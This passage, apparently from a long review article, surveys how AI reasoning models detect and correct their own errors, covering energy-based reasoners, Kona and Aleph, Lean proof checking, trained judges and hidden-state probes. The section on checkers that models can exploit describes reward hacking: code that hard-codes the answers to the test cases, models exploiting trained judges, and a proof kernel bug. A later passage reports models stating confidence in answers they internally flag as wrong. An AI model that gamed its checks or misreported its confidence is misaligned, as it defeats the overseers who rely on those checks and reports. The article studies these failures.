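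Chen and colleagues train the model in segments, as HRM's developers did, and compare the digits it produces with the solution. Unlike IRED's, their training has no term that compares the energies of right and wrong answers. The model learns its energy indirectly, because descent has to lead to the right digits. In their Sudoku tests, solved runs ended at lower energies than failed ones, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

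The training does directly penalise settling on a wrong answer. After each segment, the program measures $r$, the average relative change in the state over the last two steps, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\delta - r)/\kappa}},$$

with $\delta = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 0.05$ for Sudoku. A state that has nearly stopped changing scores close to 1, and one that is still moving scores close to 0. The convergence loss is then

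$$L_{\text{conv}} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If the state is changing by 10% per step, $p$ is 0.95. The loss is 0.05 if the answer is right and 3.05 if it is wrong. At 40% per step, $p$ is 0.05 and the two losses swap. The model therefore learns to settle when its answer is right and to keep changing its state when it is wrong. This is a direct attempt to prevent lock-in, which researchers mostly addressed in ordinary looped models with noise and repeated runs.

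In the final Sudoku version, two runs work on each training puzzle at once. After every segment, the program trains the model only on the run whose answer is closer to the solution. Both runs then continue, and the program can choose either one next time. This lets the model learn from more of the states it might encounter.

### Results on Sudoku, and what removing each part does

The model solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with a single run per puzzle. It has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 5 to 7 million for TRM, and trained in about three hours on one graphics processor. It never ran for more than four segments in training, but its accuracy kept rising when it ran for longer, from 92.0% after 8 segments to 96.8% after 16 and 99.4% after 64. When Chen and colleagues let each run stop once its gradient was small, runs averaged 5.6 segments and accuracy didn't change. A much looser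 stopping rule cut accuracy to 74%.

They report that the model needs 345 times less computation than the Equilibrium Reasoner at comparable accuracy. Most of the reduction comes from using 8 runs per puzzle instead of 128, a factor of 16, and from stopping early, a factor of about 11. Each segment also takes about half as much computation. The Equilibrium Reasoner always ran for the full 64 segments, so a good stopping rule might greatly reduce its computation too.

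Chen and colleagues started from a version with a single run per training puzzle and changed one part at a time to find out which parts matter.

| Version | One run (%) | Best of five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single run in training | 98.96 | 99.79 |
| Ordinary loop in place of energy descent | 60.05 | 76.59 |
| No convergence loss | 45.32 | 63.12 |
| Learned halting layer in place of convergence loss | 92.42 | 95.56 |
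| Fixed step size in training | 97.59 | 99.39 |
| Two runs in training | 99.36 | 99.90 |

Removing the energy lowers accuracy by 39 percentage points. This doesn't show that looped models in general need an energy, since Looped Flows reached 97.9% without one. The version without the energy kept the other settings of the Energy-Based Reasoner, and Chen and colleagues note that it differs from TRM in several ways. A loop designed to work without an energy would probably have done much better than 60%.

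Removing the convergence loss hurt performance even more. That loss depends only on how much the state changes, so in principle any looped model could use it. But the version without an energy still halted based on convergence and did poorly, so good performance in this design evidently requires both parts. Chen and colleagues think the convergence loss mainly prevents the model from memorising its training puzzles, as learned halting did for Huang and colleagues. If so, these tests can't show how much of the gain came from avoiding wrong fixed points.

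### A maze energy that favoured detours

An early version of the model for Maze-Hard could give a path with an unnecessary detour a lower energy than the shortest route. The energy is a sum over the cells of the maze, and the network had learned to give negative numbers to cells on the path, so a longer path added more negative numbers to the sum. Descent on the energy could therefore make a good answer worse.

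Chen and colleagues solved this by forcing every cell's number to be positive, after which the model gave path cells higher numbers than open ones. Sudoku doesn't have this problem because every finished grid has the same number of filled cells. A score for the whole answer can therefore be systematically wrong, and in this case the researchers had to understand the task to fix it.

The final maze model matched the answer key on 87.4% of the mazes, about the same as the best looped models. If any shortest path counts as correct, it solved 94.1%. Training with two runs brought no improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that 1,000 training mazes are too few, but they didn't test whether more would help.

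### Problems with several right answers

An energy can have several low points, so it should suit problems with more than one solution. Chen and colleagues tested this on N-Queens, the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model received boards with some queens already in place and tried each one 20 times. On ten-by-ten boards, it found 92.0% of the distinct solutions that 20 attempts could have found, while GRAM, an earlier looped model that uses randomness, found 57.5%.

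This required Chen and colleagues to change the training so that each run was compared with the nearest valid solution. Comparing every run with one fixed solution penalises runs that are heading towards another valid one. On eight-by-eight boards, the change raised single-run accuracy from 72.2% to 100%. The method needs training problems with more than one known solution, but not a complete list of solutions. Accuracy was 90.7% with at most two solutions per problem and 98.6% with eight.

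### The cost of second derivatives

An ordinary looped model computes its next state in one pass through the network. An energy-based model computes the energy and then works backwards through the network to get the gradient, so each step requires two passes.

Training is harder still, because it requires derivatives of derivatives. Suppose that the first two-cell energy had a learned weight, $E = w(a+b-1)^2$. With a step size of 0.25, one step subtracts $0.5\,w\,(a+b-1)$ from each number. To improve $w$, the training program has to know how this step changes as $w$ changes. The step is itself a derivative of the energy, so the program needs a second derivative,

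$$\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial w\, \partial a} = 2(a+b-1).$$

In a real model, the program does this for all the weights and through several consecutive steps. Chen and colleagues limited it to the last seven steps of each segment and wrote custom graphics-processor code to speed it up. These derivatives can also make training unstable, so the researchers capped the size of each adjustment to the weights on some tasks. The method has more settings to choose than an ordinary loop, including the step size and the amount of noise, but they found that the same choices worked reasonably well across their tests.

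On Sudoku, training took 15% less total computation than GRAM's, but on N-Queens and a graph-colouring task it took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as much, mainly because of the additional runs. It is unknown whether the method would remain practical in a model thousands of times larger, and Chen and colleagues list more efficient training as future work.

### What Logical Intelligence has disclosed about Kona

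Logical Intelligence calls Kona 1.0 the first commercial energy-based reasoning model. The company says Kona produces a complete chain of reasoning at once, as lists of numbers instead of words. A learned energy function scores the chain, whether complete or partial, and the system uses approximate gradients to adjust the faulty parts. Kona can also work backwards from a target, such as a statement to prove. Language models communicate with people, and a program called Aleph coordinates the components.

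Logical Intelligence says that Kona solves Sudoku by proposing a full grid, scoring it against all the rules together, and revising the cells that break them. This method resembles that of the published research models. Kona easily beat language models in the company's own demonstration, but the company's descriptions of Kona omit its size, its training data, the form of its energy function and the way it learns. Without these details, outside researchers can't reproduce Kona or tell how it differs from the models of Du and his colleagues.

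The most important missing detail is how Kona was trained. The company says it didn't train Kona on solved puzzles and that Kona "learns the constraint structure", but doesn't say from what. In a separate experiment, it trained the model on solutions with half of the digits hidden. If engineers wrote the rules of Sudoku into the energy, Kona would be closer to a conventional solver than to a model that learned what a valid grid looks like. Researchers have built systems with the rules written in. Chen and colleagues mention a 2026 model that chooses among a looped model's answers using energies based on each puzzle's known rules.

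The company's statements also conflict on how general Kona is. In the launch announcement, its chief executive, Eve Bodnia, said Kona showed "the first credible signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which she described as including the ability to improve without retraining for each task. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an interview with the company's chief strategy officer, describes energy-based models as trained on a dataset for a particular task. For instance, a customer might supply examples of stable and unstable molecules, and Kona would search for new stable ones. If the summary is accurate, Kona is a method for building specialised solvers.

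The same summary emphasises that such models give the same result every time. This helps an engineer who has to certify a system, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time. Logical Intelligence's product page *Kona 1.0* goes further and promises to replace "trust with proof". A learned energy can't provide proof alone, since a low value shows only that the answer fits what the model has learned, which can be wrong, as with the maze model that favoured detours.

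Logical Intelligence has since added a second model, Gesha, for reasoning about text. The company says on its website that both models reason in hidden states. It also advertises a tenfold gain in efficiency but doesn't say what it measured or how Gesha works.

Logical Intelligence's proofs come from Aleph, which has a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems that require machine-checkable proofs. In an earlier announcement, the company described Aleph as an internal tool built on a language model. Aleph's results are therefore better evidence for combining a language model with a proof checker than for energy-based reasoning.

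## The view that reliable correction needs an outside check

Aleph gets its error signal from Lean, a program that checks proofs but doesn't write them. Some researchers think the source of the error signal matters more than the kind of model that responds to it. If they are right, a left-to-right model with a good verifier should correct itself more reliably than a looped or energy-based model that relies on its own assessment.

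### Removing the answer key

By 2023, several studies had reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing and revising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. The model therefore revised only its wrong answers, so revision couldn't make a right answer wrong, and each retry was another chance to get the answer right.

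Huang and colleagues ran this procedure on two OpenAI models, with and without the answer key. Without the key, the model went through two rounds of reviewing its answer, writing feedback and answering again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
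| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every case. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options often looked relevant, so asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems may have led it to switch answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

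They found simpler explanations for two other reported successes. Copies of a model debating one another reached 83.0% accuracy on school arithmetic using nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In a task that required writing with a list of given words, the original researchers had given the model clearer instructions for revising than for writing the first draft. With clear instructions from the start, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

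Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the wider literature with similar objections in mind. They found no reliable evidence that asking a model to criticise its own best effort improves its answers on general tasks. Models revised well when they had reliable feedback, so they concluded that the bottleneck is producing that feedback.

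Kamoi and colleagues allowed for two exceptions. Training can teach a model to correct itself, though many of the methods they surveyed needed more than 100,000 examples. Some answers also split into parts that are easy to check. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for instance, can check each name separately.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared self-criticism with feedback from a sound outside verifier on reasoning and planning problems. Self-criticism often made the model's results worse than its first guess, while the verifier's feedback improved them. But the model also did well without any criticism when it made many guesses and the verifier picked out a correct one, so some of the benefit of a verifier comes from resampling.

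### Does the result hold for reasoning models?

Newer models learn to check their work during training, but revising without guidance barely helped the models tested in *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). TheLLM benchmark covered 34 models and 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items that a good answer should satisfy. With up to five turns and no guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which items they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

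This comparison overstates how much realistic feedback helps. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a list of failed items can reveal part of the answer. The small gains without guidance are better evidence for this view, and they match what Huang and colleagues found in older models.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports better results for unaided revision. Across five models, a second attempt removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

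A model can check a SAT answer by substituting its values into the formula, but the multiple-choice questions seldom allow such a direct check. A model therefore needs a dependable check, which it can carry out itself on some problems. Training can also extend what a model can check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practicing it.

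Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checking model helps a solving model. Suppose that the solver is right with probability $a$, and that the checker passes a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the solver keeps trying until the checker passes an answer, the chance that this answer is right is

$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}.$$

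Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker passes 90% of its right answers. If the checker also passes 60% of wrong answers, accuracy among the accepted answers rises only to 69%. If it passes 10% of wrong answers, accuracy rises to 93%. An exact checker passes no wrong answers, so every answer it accepts is right, even if it rejects some right ones.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, and most when the checker came from a different family of models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers as correct. The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves again. Qwen3 models already wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so Lu and colleagues suspect that another check could find little more.

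The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found that almost every new system it covered bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the results of running code or searching for information.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

A program checks a finished Sudoku by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the grid matches the clues. This takes a few hundred simple comparisons, however hard the puzzle was. Solving the puzzle can take many more. A puzzle with 25 clues has 56 empty cells, and there are $9^{56}$, or about $3 \times 10^{53}$, ways to fill them. Logic rules out nearly all of these, but even a good conventional program often has to guess and backtrack on Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

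Anyone with a verifier can solve the problem slowly by proposing answers and testing each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that the gap between checking and solving is therefore the computation the search requires. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether a clever method can always avoid that search.

Checking can be as hard as solving when the work is unfinished. A half-filled Sudoku can obey every rule and still have no solution, and finding this out may take as much work as solving the rest of the puzzle. The difficulty of checking also depends on what the answer has to achieve. It is easy to confirm that a path leads out of a maze, but confirming that no shorter path exists takes about as much work as finding the shortest one.

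Reasoning may not help a model check plain facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) asked models for winning lottery numbers, among other things. For draws up to 2010, Google's Gemini 3 models almost never produced the right numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer, while the others gave wrong numbers. Nothing about a lottery number shows whether it won, so a model that doesn't remember the draw has to look it up.

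### Program tests

A program test runs a model's work and compares the result with the expected one. For code, the test can return the failing input, the output and any error message. The surrounding program adds this report to the text the model reads before its next attempt. Tests can catch crashes and wrong results without anyone having to understand the code.

The same idea works outside programming. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes an office assistant that recalculates its spreadsheets with LibreOffice, a free office program, to check the numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports on models given a tool that tests whether the web addresses they cite exist. In the final answers, 0.6% of the addresses from GPT-5.1 were dead, compared with 7.5% from the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano used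 the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds.

A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim, and a passed test shows only that the code works on the inputs somebody tried. Leonardo de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, describes in his talk *Lean* how an AI model translated zlib, a widely used file compression program, into Lean. The translation passed zlib's tests, and the model then proved it correct for every possible input.

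### Hand-written constraints

Engineers can also write a task's requirements as rules and count how many an answer breaks. An energy-based model can use this count as its energy, while a language model usually receives a written list of the broken rules.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 models use such a list. In one task, the model had to write a text of an exact length that contained certain phrases. After each draft, a program reported the current length, how many words to add or remove, and which phrases were missing. The model could revise up to eight times.

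Across three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0%, and the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, 17.4%. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B scored 56.0%. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, which Qwen had written, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. Another Qwen model typically left a text's length unchanged, whether the report required ten fewer words or twenty more.

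These results weaken the claim that the source of feedback matters more than the model, because the models differed enormously even with perfect feedback. For the two strongest models, though, perfect feedback was nearly enough. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare architectures, so a model that can rewrite its earlier words might make better use of the same feedback.

Constraints cover only what somebody wrote down. A text can have the right length and contain every required phrase but still be dull or false.

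### Proof checkers

In Lean, a person or a model writes a precise statement and a proof of it, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error, which the model reads before trying again. Unlike a test, an accepted proof covers every case. The method now works on large projects. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

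The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the bug made it possible to prove any statement, including false ones.

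The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, and proved it consistent. A false proof would now have to get past every checker, which is much less likely than a bug in one.

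### How Aleph combines a language model with Lean

Logical Intelligence designed Aleph to work with various reasoning models, including Kona. Aleph uses them in three ways:

1. It has a model break the problem into smaller statements.
2. It has a model write possible proofs of these statements, which Lean checks.
3. It has a model revise the overall plan, depending on which statements it managed to prove.

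In December 2025, Aleph solved 76% of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, according to Logical Intelligence. It later solved 668 with GPT-5.2 as its reasoning model. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that Aleph had solved all 672 by August 2026. The average problem took about six hours, $74 and 2,538 checks by Lean, and the most expensive problem cost $1,469.

Aleph's success with GPT-5.2 supports the view that a good verifier can make up for the limits of left-to-right writing. Other systems support it too. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a language model that uses only 6 billion parameters at a time and solved 587 of the same problems with Lean's help. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) got state-of-the-art results from general-purpose language models, which struggle to write Lean proofs on their own.

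It is less clear how much of Aleph's success comes from self-correction. It used about 140 Lean checks for every intermediate result it proved. Some of those attempts must have repaired earlier ones, but others may have been fresh guesses, and the published totals don't separate them. Persistence also has limits on harder problems. In May 2026, Aleph proved 14 of 41 research-level theorems, the best result in a comparison published in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026).

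Aleph also found that 28 of the PutnamBench problems, about 4%, had been mistranslated from English into Lean, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Aleph could notice the mistakes because it had both versions. Lean alone couldn't have found them, because it checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches what its author meant. Correctly translating the requirements of a power grid or a chip is probably harder than translating an exam question.

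### Trained judges

Where nobody can write exact rules, developers use a model to judge the answers. The judge can detect weak arguments and misread questions that no fixed test would catch. It returns a score, which a program can use to choose among answers, or a written criticism for the answering model to read. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), criticism from a trained judge raised one model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 65% to 71%, but raised another's by only one point.

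Judges also make mistakes in both directions. Lu and colleagues found judges that passed too many wrong answers, while *LUCID* (2026) describes one that rejected too many right steps. That judge, GPT-5-mini, was accurate on the early steps of mathematical solutions, but in the last fifth it passed only 59.9% of steps when 92.1% were sound. One reason seems to be that it confused a step's validity with its closeness to the final answer. A model that acted on these judgements would rewrite many sound steps.

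A judge may also share the blind spots of the model it judges. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of learned judges, along with bias and inconsistency. It proposes instead learning small Python checks from labelled examples. These checks always give the same result for the same input, but they work only for qualities that a short program can measure.

### Tasks without a checker, and checkers that models can exploit

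Many tasks have no outside check, which is the most obvious objection to relying on one. No program can establish that an essay is insightful or a business plan is wise. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues for pairing language models with sound verifiers, but concedes that nobody can write such verifiers for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. It adds that without a verifier, a model's self-criticism looks better than it is, because nothing exposes the errors. On such tasks a judge can still raise the average quality of the answers, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer is good.

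Training against a checker creates a further problem because it rewards whatever passes, whether or not it solves the task. Suppose a developer rewards a model for code that sorts three test lists correctly. A program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers earns the full reward but can't sort any other list. If the model produces such a program during training, the reward will make similar programs more common. Testing on fresh random lists would catch this program, but not every program that passes without solving the task.

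Proof checkers are much harder to exploit, but before the July fix, a system rewarded for every proof Lean accepted would have received full reward for the false Collatz proof. Trained judges are the easiest to exploit, since a model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. DeepSeek avoided trained judges for R1-Zero because it had found that models could exploit them in long training runs. This limited training to problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and code.

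## Can a model tell from the inside that its answer is wrong?

When a task has no outside check, a system has to find its errors using numbers it computes itself. The designs described so far provide five such error signals.

| Signal | What it measures | How a wrong answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability and entropy | How strongly the model prefers one token at each position | The model is confident of a wrong token |
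| Learned halting score | The model's estimate that its current answer is right | The estimate is mistaken |
| Change in the hidden state | How far the last step moved the state | The state has settled at a wrong answer |
| Gradient size | How steeply the energy slopes at the current state | The slope is flat at a wrong answer too |
| Energy | How well the answer fits the problem, according to a learned function | The function gives a wrong answer a low energy |

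None of these five signals directly measures correctness. A Sudoku grid is correct if it obeys the rules and matches the clues, but the system computes the signals with learned weights, which may capture the rules imperfectly. In most designs, only the halting score is trained to predict correctness. The others measure confidence, stability or fit.

In an energy-based model, each step is proportional to the gradient, so a small gradient also means a small change in the state. Noise and rescaling make this relationship less exact in practice, but Chen and colleagues found that either quantity can be used to decide when to stop. An ordinary looped model has no energy function, so only the change in state can be used.

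A signal averaged over a whole answer can also hide a local error. DiffusionGemma counts a canvas of 256 tokens as confident when its average entropy is at most 0.005. Suppose that 255 tokens have zero entropy and the remaining one, which may be the answer to the problem, is split evenly between two digits. The average entropy is then $0.69/256$, or about 0.0027, so the canvas still counts as confident.

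### Choosing and stopping by energy

The best evidence for internal signals comes from the Energy-Based Reasoner. Chen and colleagues found that its successful Sudoku runs ended with lower energy, a small gradient, and a state that had almost stopped changing. In failed runs, the gradient stayed larger and the state kept changing.

They then ran the model several times on each puzzle and chose the answer with the lowest energy, the smallest gradient or the smallest change. For comparison, they also chose using the answer key, which succeeds whenever at least one run is right. Choosing by energy did almost as well as using the key, and better than choosing the run that had settled most. A run can settle on a wrong answer, but wrong answers usually have higher energy than right ones.

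The benefit is clearest when the runs are short. With 8 segments per run, a single run solved 92.0% of the puzzles, and the lowest-energy answer from eight runs was right on 99.6%. The extra runs produced the right answers, as in any resampling, but the model picked them out without outside help.

Chen and colleagues also varied the gradient threshold at which a run stops. Higher thresholds stop the model sooner.

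| Gradient threshold | Average segments | One run (%) | Lowest energy of eight runs (%) | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 64 | 99.4 | 99.9 | – |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 10.8-fold |
| 1 | 3.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 17.4-fold |
| 2 | 3.5 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 17.6-fold |
| 5 | 2.1 | 74.2 | 95.7 | 29.7-fold |

At a threshold of 5, about a quarter of the runs ended with a wrong answer, yet the lowest-energy answer was right on 95.7% of the puzzles. The energy can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones even when the gradient stops the runs too early.

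Using energy to choose among five runs helped less on mazes, raising the share of shortest paths found from 94.1% to 94.8%. The runs may all have failed on the same mazes, or wrong paths may have had better energy scores than correct ones. Chen and colleagues compared energy with the answer key only on Sudoku, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

Self-correction might also require more of the energy than these tests do. A system can choose among several answers to a puzzle as long as the right one has lower energy than the wrong ones, but to judge a single answer, it needs an energy cut-off that works for every puzzle. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a cut-off.

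### How much a halting score reveals

A learned halting score is the most direct attempt to measure correctness. The Tiny Recursive Model's score rises when the model escapes from a wrong answer. Sghaier and colleagues averaged the score over 100 pencil puzzles and found that it also follows the share of correct cells, so it seems to reflect how much of the answer is right, at least on familiar kinds of puzzle.

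*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) measured how useful such a score is in practice. It covers 24 looped models whose weights had been compressed to save computation. Each could finish some puzzles with a few extra steps at full precision. Choosing those puzzles by their halting score gave an average accuracy of 73.9%, only about two percentage points above the 72.0% reached when the same number of extra steps went to puzzles chosen at random.

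*RecurTrace* (2026) reports a cleaner result on mathematics questions. Its halting layer was trained to imitate an oracle that could compare the model's answers with the correct one. Using this layer to choose when to stop, instead of running a fixed number of passes, corrected 56 wrong answers and made 3 right answers wrong. Most of the corrections were on the few questions that received more than two passes.

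### Settling at a wrong answer

A stable hidden state does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu traced the hidden state of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) as it worked on hard Sudokus. In some failed runs the state kept changing without settling, but in others it stopped changing at a wrong answer.

For one puzzle, researchers started the model from many different states. The state consistently moved towards the closer of two fixed points, one right and one wrong. The model solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started near the right one, but got stuck for many segments or permanently when it started near the wrong one.

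Ren and Liu also counted the broken rules in the model's grids. A row with two 7s adds 1, and a box with three 4s adds 2. The wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count. On the way from there to the right answer, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. A system that accepted only changes that reduced the count would therefore stay at the wrong answer. It could tell from the nonzero count that the answer was wrong, but it couldn't reach the right one by following the count downward. Ren and Liu caution that HRM may not be minimising anything like this count.

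Disagreement between runs can expose some of these errors. Ren and Liu gave HRM nine copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, dropped the runs in which its halting score never triggered a stop, and took the most common answer from the rest. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Evidently, the model can get stuck at a wrong fixed point on one version of a puzzle but not on another.

### An energy that barely tracked errors

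Energy can fail as an error signal too. Johansson (2026), in *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, built a small model that represents its reasoning as a series of hidden states and lowers the energy of the whole series. On arithmetic problems, the correlation between the final energy and the size of the error was $r = 0.073$, so energy accounted for only about half of one percent of the variation in error. The energy was also almost flat, so descent had no direction to follow.

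This is weak evidence against energy in general, because the model could hardly do arithmetic with or without descent. Its results on small logic problems are more worrying. Answers read directly from the first hidden state were about 95% correct, but accuracy dropped to about 56% after descent, even though the energy fell steadily.

Johansson mainly blames the layers that turn a hidden state into an answer. They were trained only on states from before descent, and descent moved the state into regions that training hadn't covered. The energy was also flawed. It was trained by comparing a model series of states with a distorted copy, without using the final answer, so it measured whether the reasoning had the expected shape rather than whether the result was right. Johansson proposes fixes for both problems but gives no full results for them.

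### Repetition that looks like confidence

An early version of DiffusionGemma had the opposite problem, a strong signal that was wrong. Google DeepMind tested the model after its first stage of training, using the usual limit of 48 refinement steps. On difficult science questions, it began with sound reasoning and then repeated the same few tokens. Once the repetition fills the canvas, each token is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the entropy collapses. The predictions also stop changing. With both stopping conditions met, the model finished early with useless text.

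The number of steps was also misleading. This version used few steps because it was stopping at wrong answers, which made it look efficient.

The second stage of training removed most of these loops, though the released model still occasionally gets stuck repeating a word such as "the". That stage rewarded good answers, but it also lowered the model's entropy so that it would need fewer steps. Low entropy in the final model therefore comes partly from training for speed and can't be taken simply as evidence that the text is right.

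### Errors that models catch only in a user's text

Left-to-right models can miss an error in their own writing even when they have the knowledge to spot it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own response. In the simplest case, the error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the statement when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own response, the model finished without correcting it.

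Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}},$$

where $P_{\text{own}}$ and $P_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of problems on which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own text and in the user's. The blind spot is 0 if the model does equally well in both cases and 1 if it never recovers from an error of its own. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, it averaged 64.5%. Because the error is identical in both cases, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

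The figure applies to planted errors, and the effect is much smaller for natural ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. It is unclear whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it. So asking a model to treat its work as somebody else's probably recovers only a small part of what it misses.

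The blind spot seems to come from training. In five common collections of example responses, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. Two collections written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per response. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school arithmetic, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

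Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. This result is consistent with von Recum and colleagues' finding that "Wait" hardly helped after a wrong step, because they tested reasoning models that already recovered from most such steps.

### Error information in a text model's hidden state

A model's statements about its confidence can also be less informative than its hidden state. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's hidden state whether its solution was right. The probe would rank a right solution above a wrong one 95% of the time. When asked to rate their confidence out of 5, the models averaged 4.55 for their wrong solutions and 4.87 for their right ones.

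Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally while expressing confidence in them. But the probe already ranked solutions correctly 79% of the time after the first step of reasoning, when many of the errors had probably not happened yet. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the probe was detecting how hard the question was.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's hidden state predicts its own success better than another model's hidden state does. Both models read only the question. On the full test sets, the two states usually predicted success about equally well. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, so that the predictions couldn't rely on difficulty the models shared. On these questions, a model's own state had an advantage of about 5%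 for factual questions, perhaps because it reflects whether that model remembers the fact, but no advantage for mathematics. These results suggest that much of what probes detect is available from any competent model that reads the question, though a separate error signal could still arise later, during the reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues also tried four ways of using their probe's signal to correct errors: adjusting the hidden state, copying parts of it from other runs, choosing among several solutions with the probe, and having the model revise its work. All four failed. One difficulty is that a signal for the whole solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) therefore trains probes to find the step after which the model can no longer reach a right answer, since a system would have to restart from before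 that point.

Models can sometimes recover from an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of models from the R1 family. On school arithmetic, the models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in their reasoning. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Something in the hidden state evidently helped them recover, but nobody has yet found a dependable way to use such information to repair errors.

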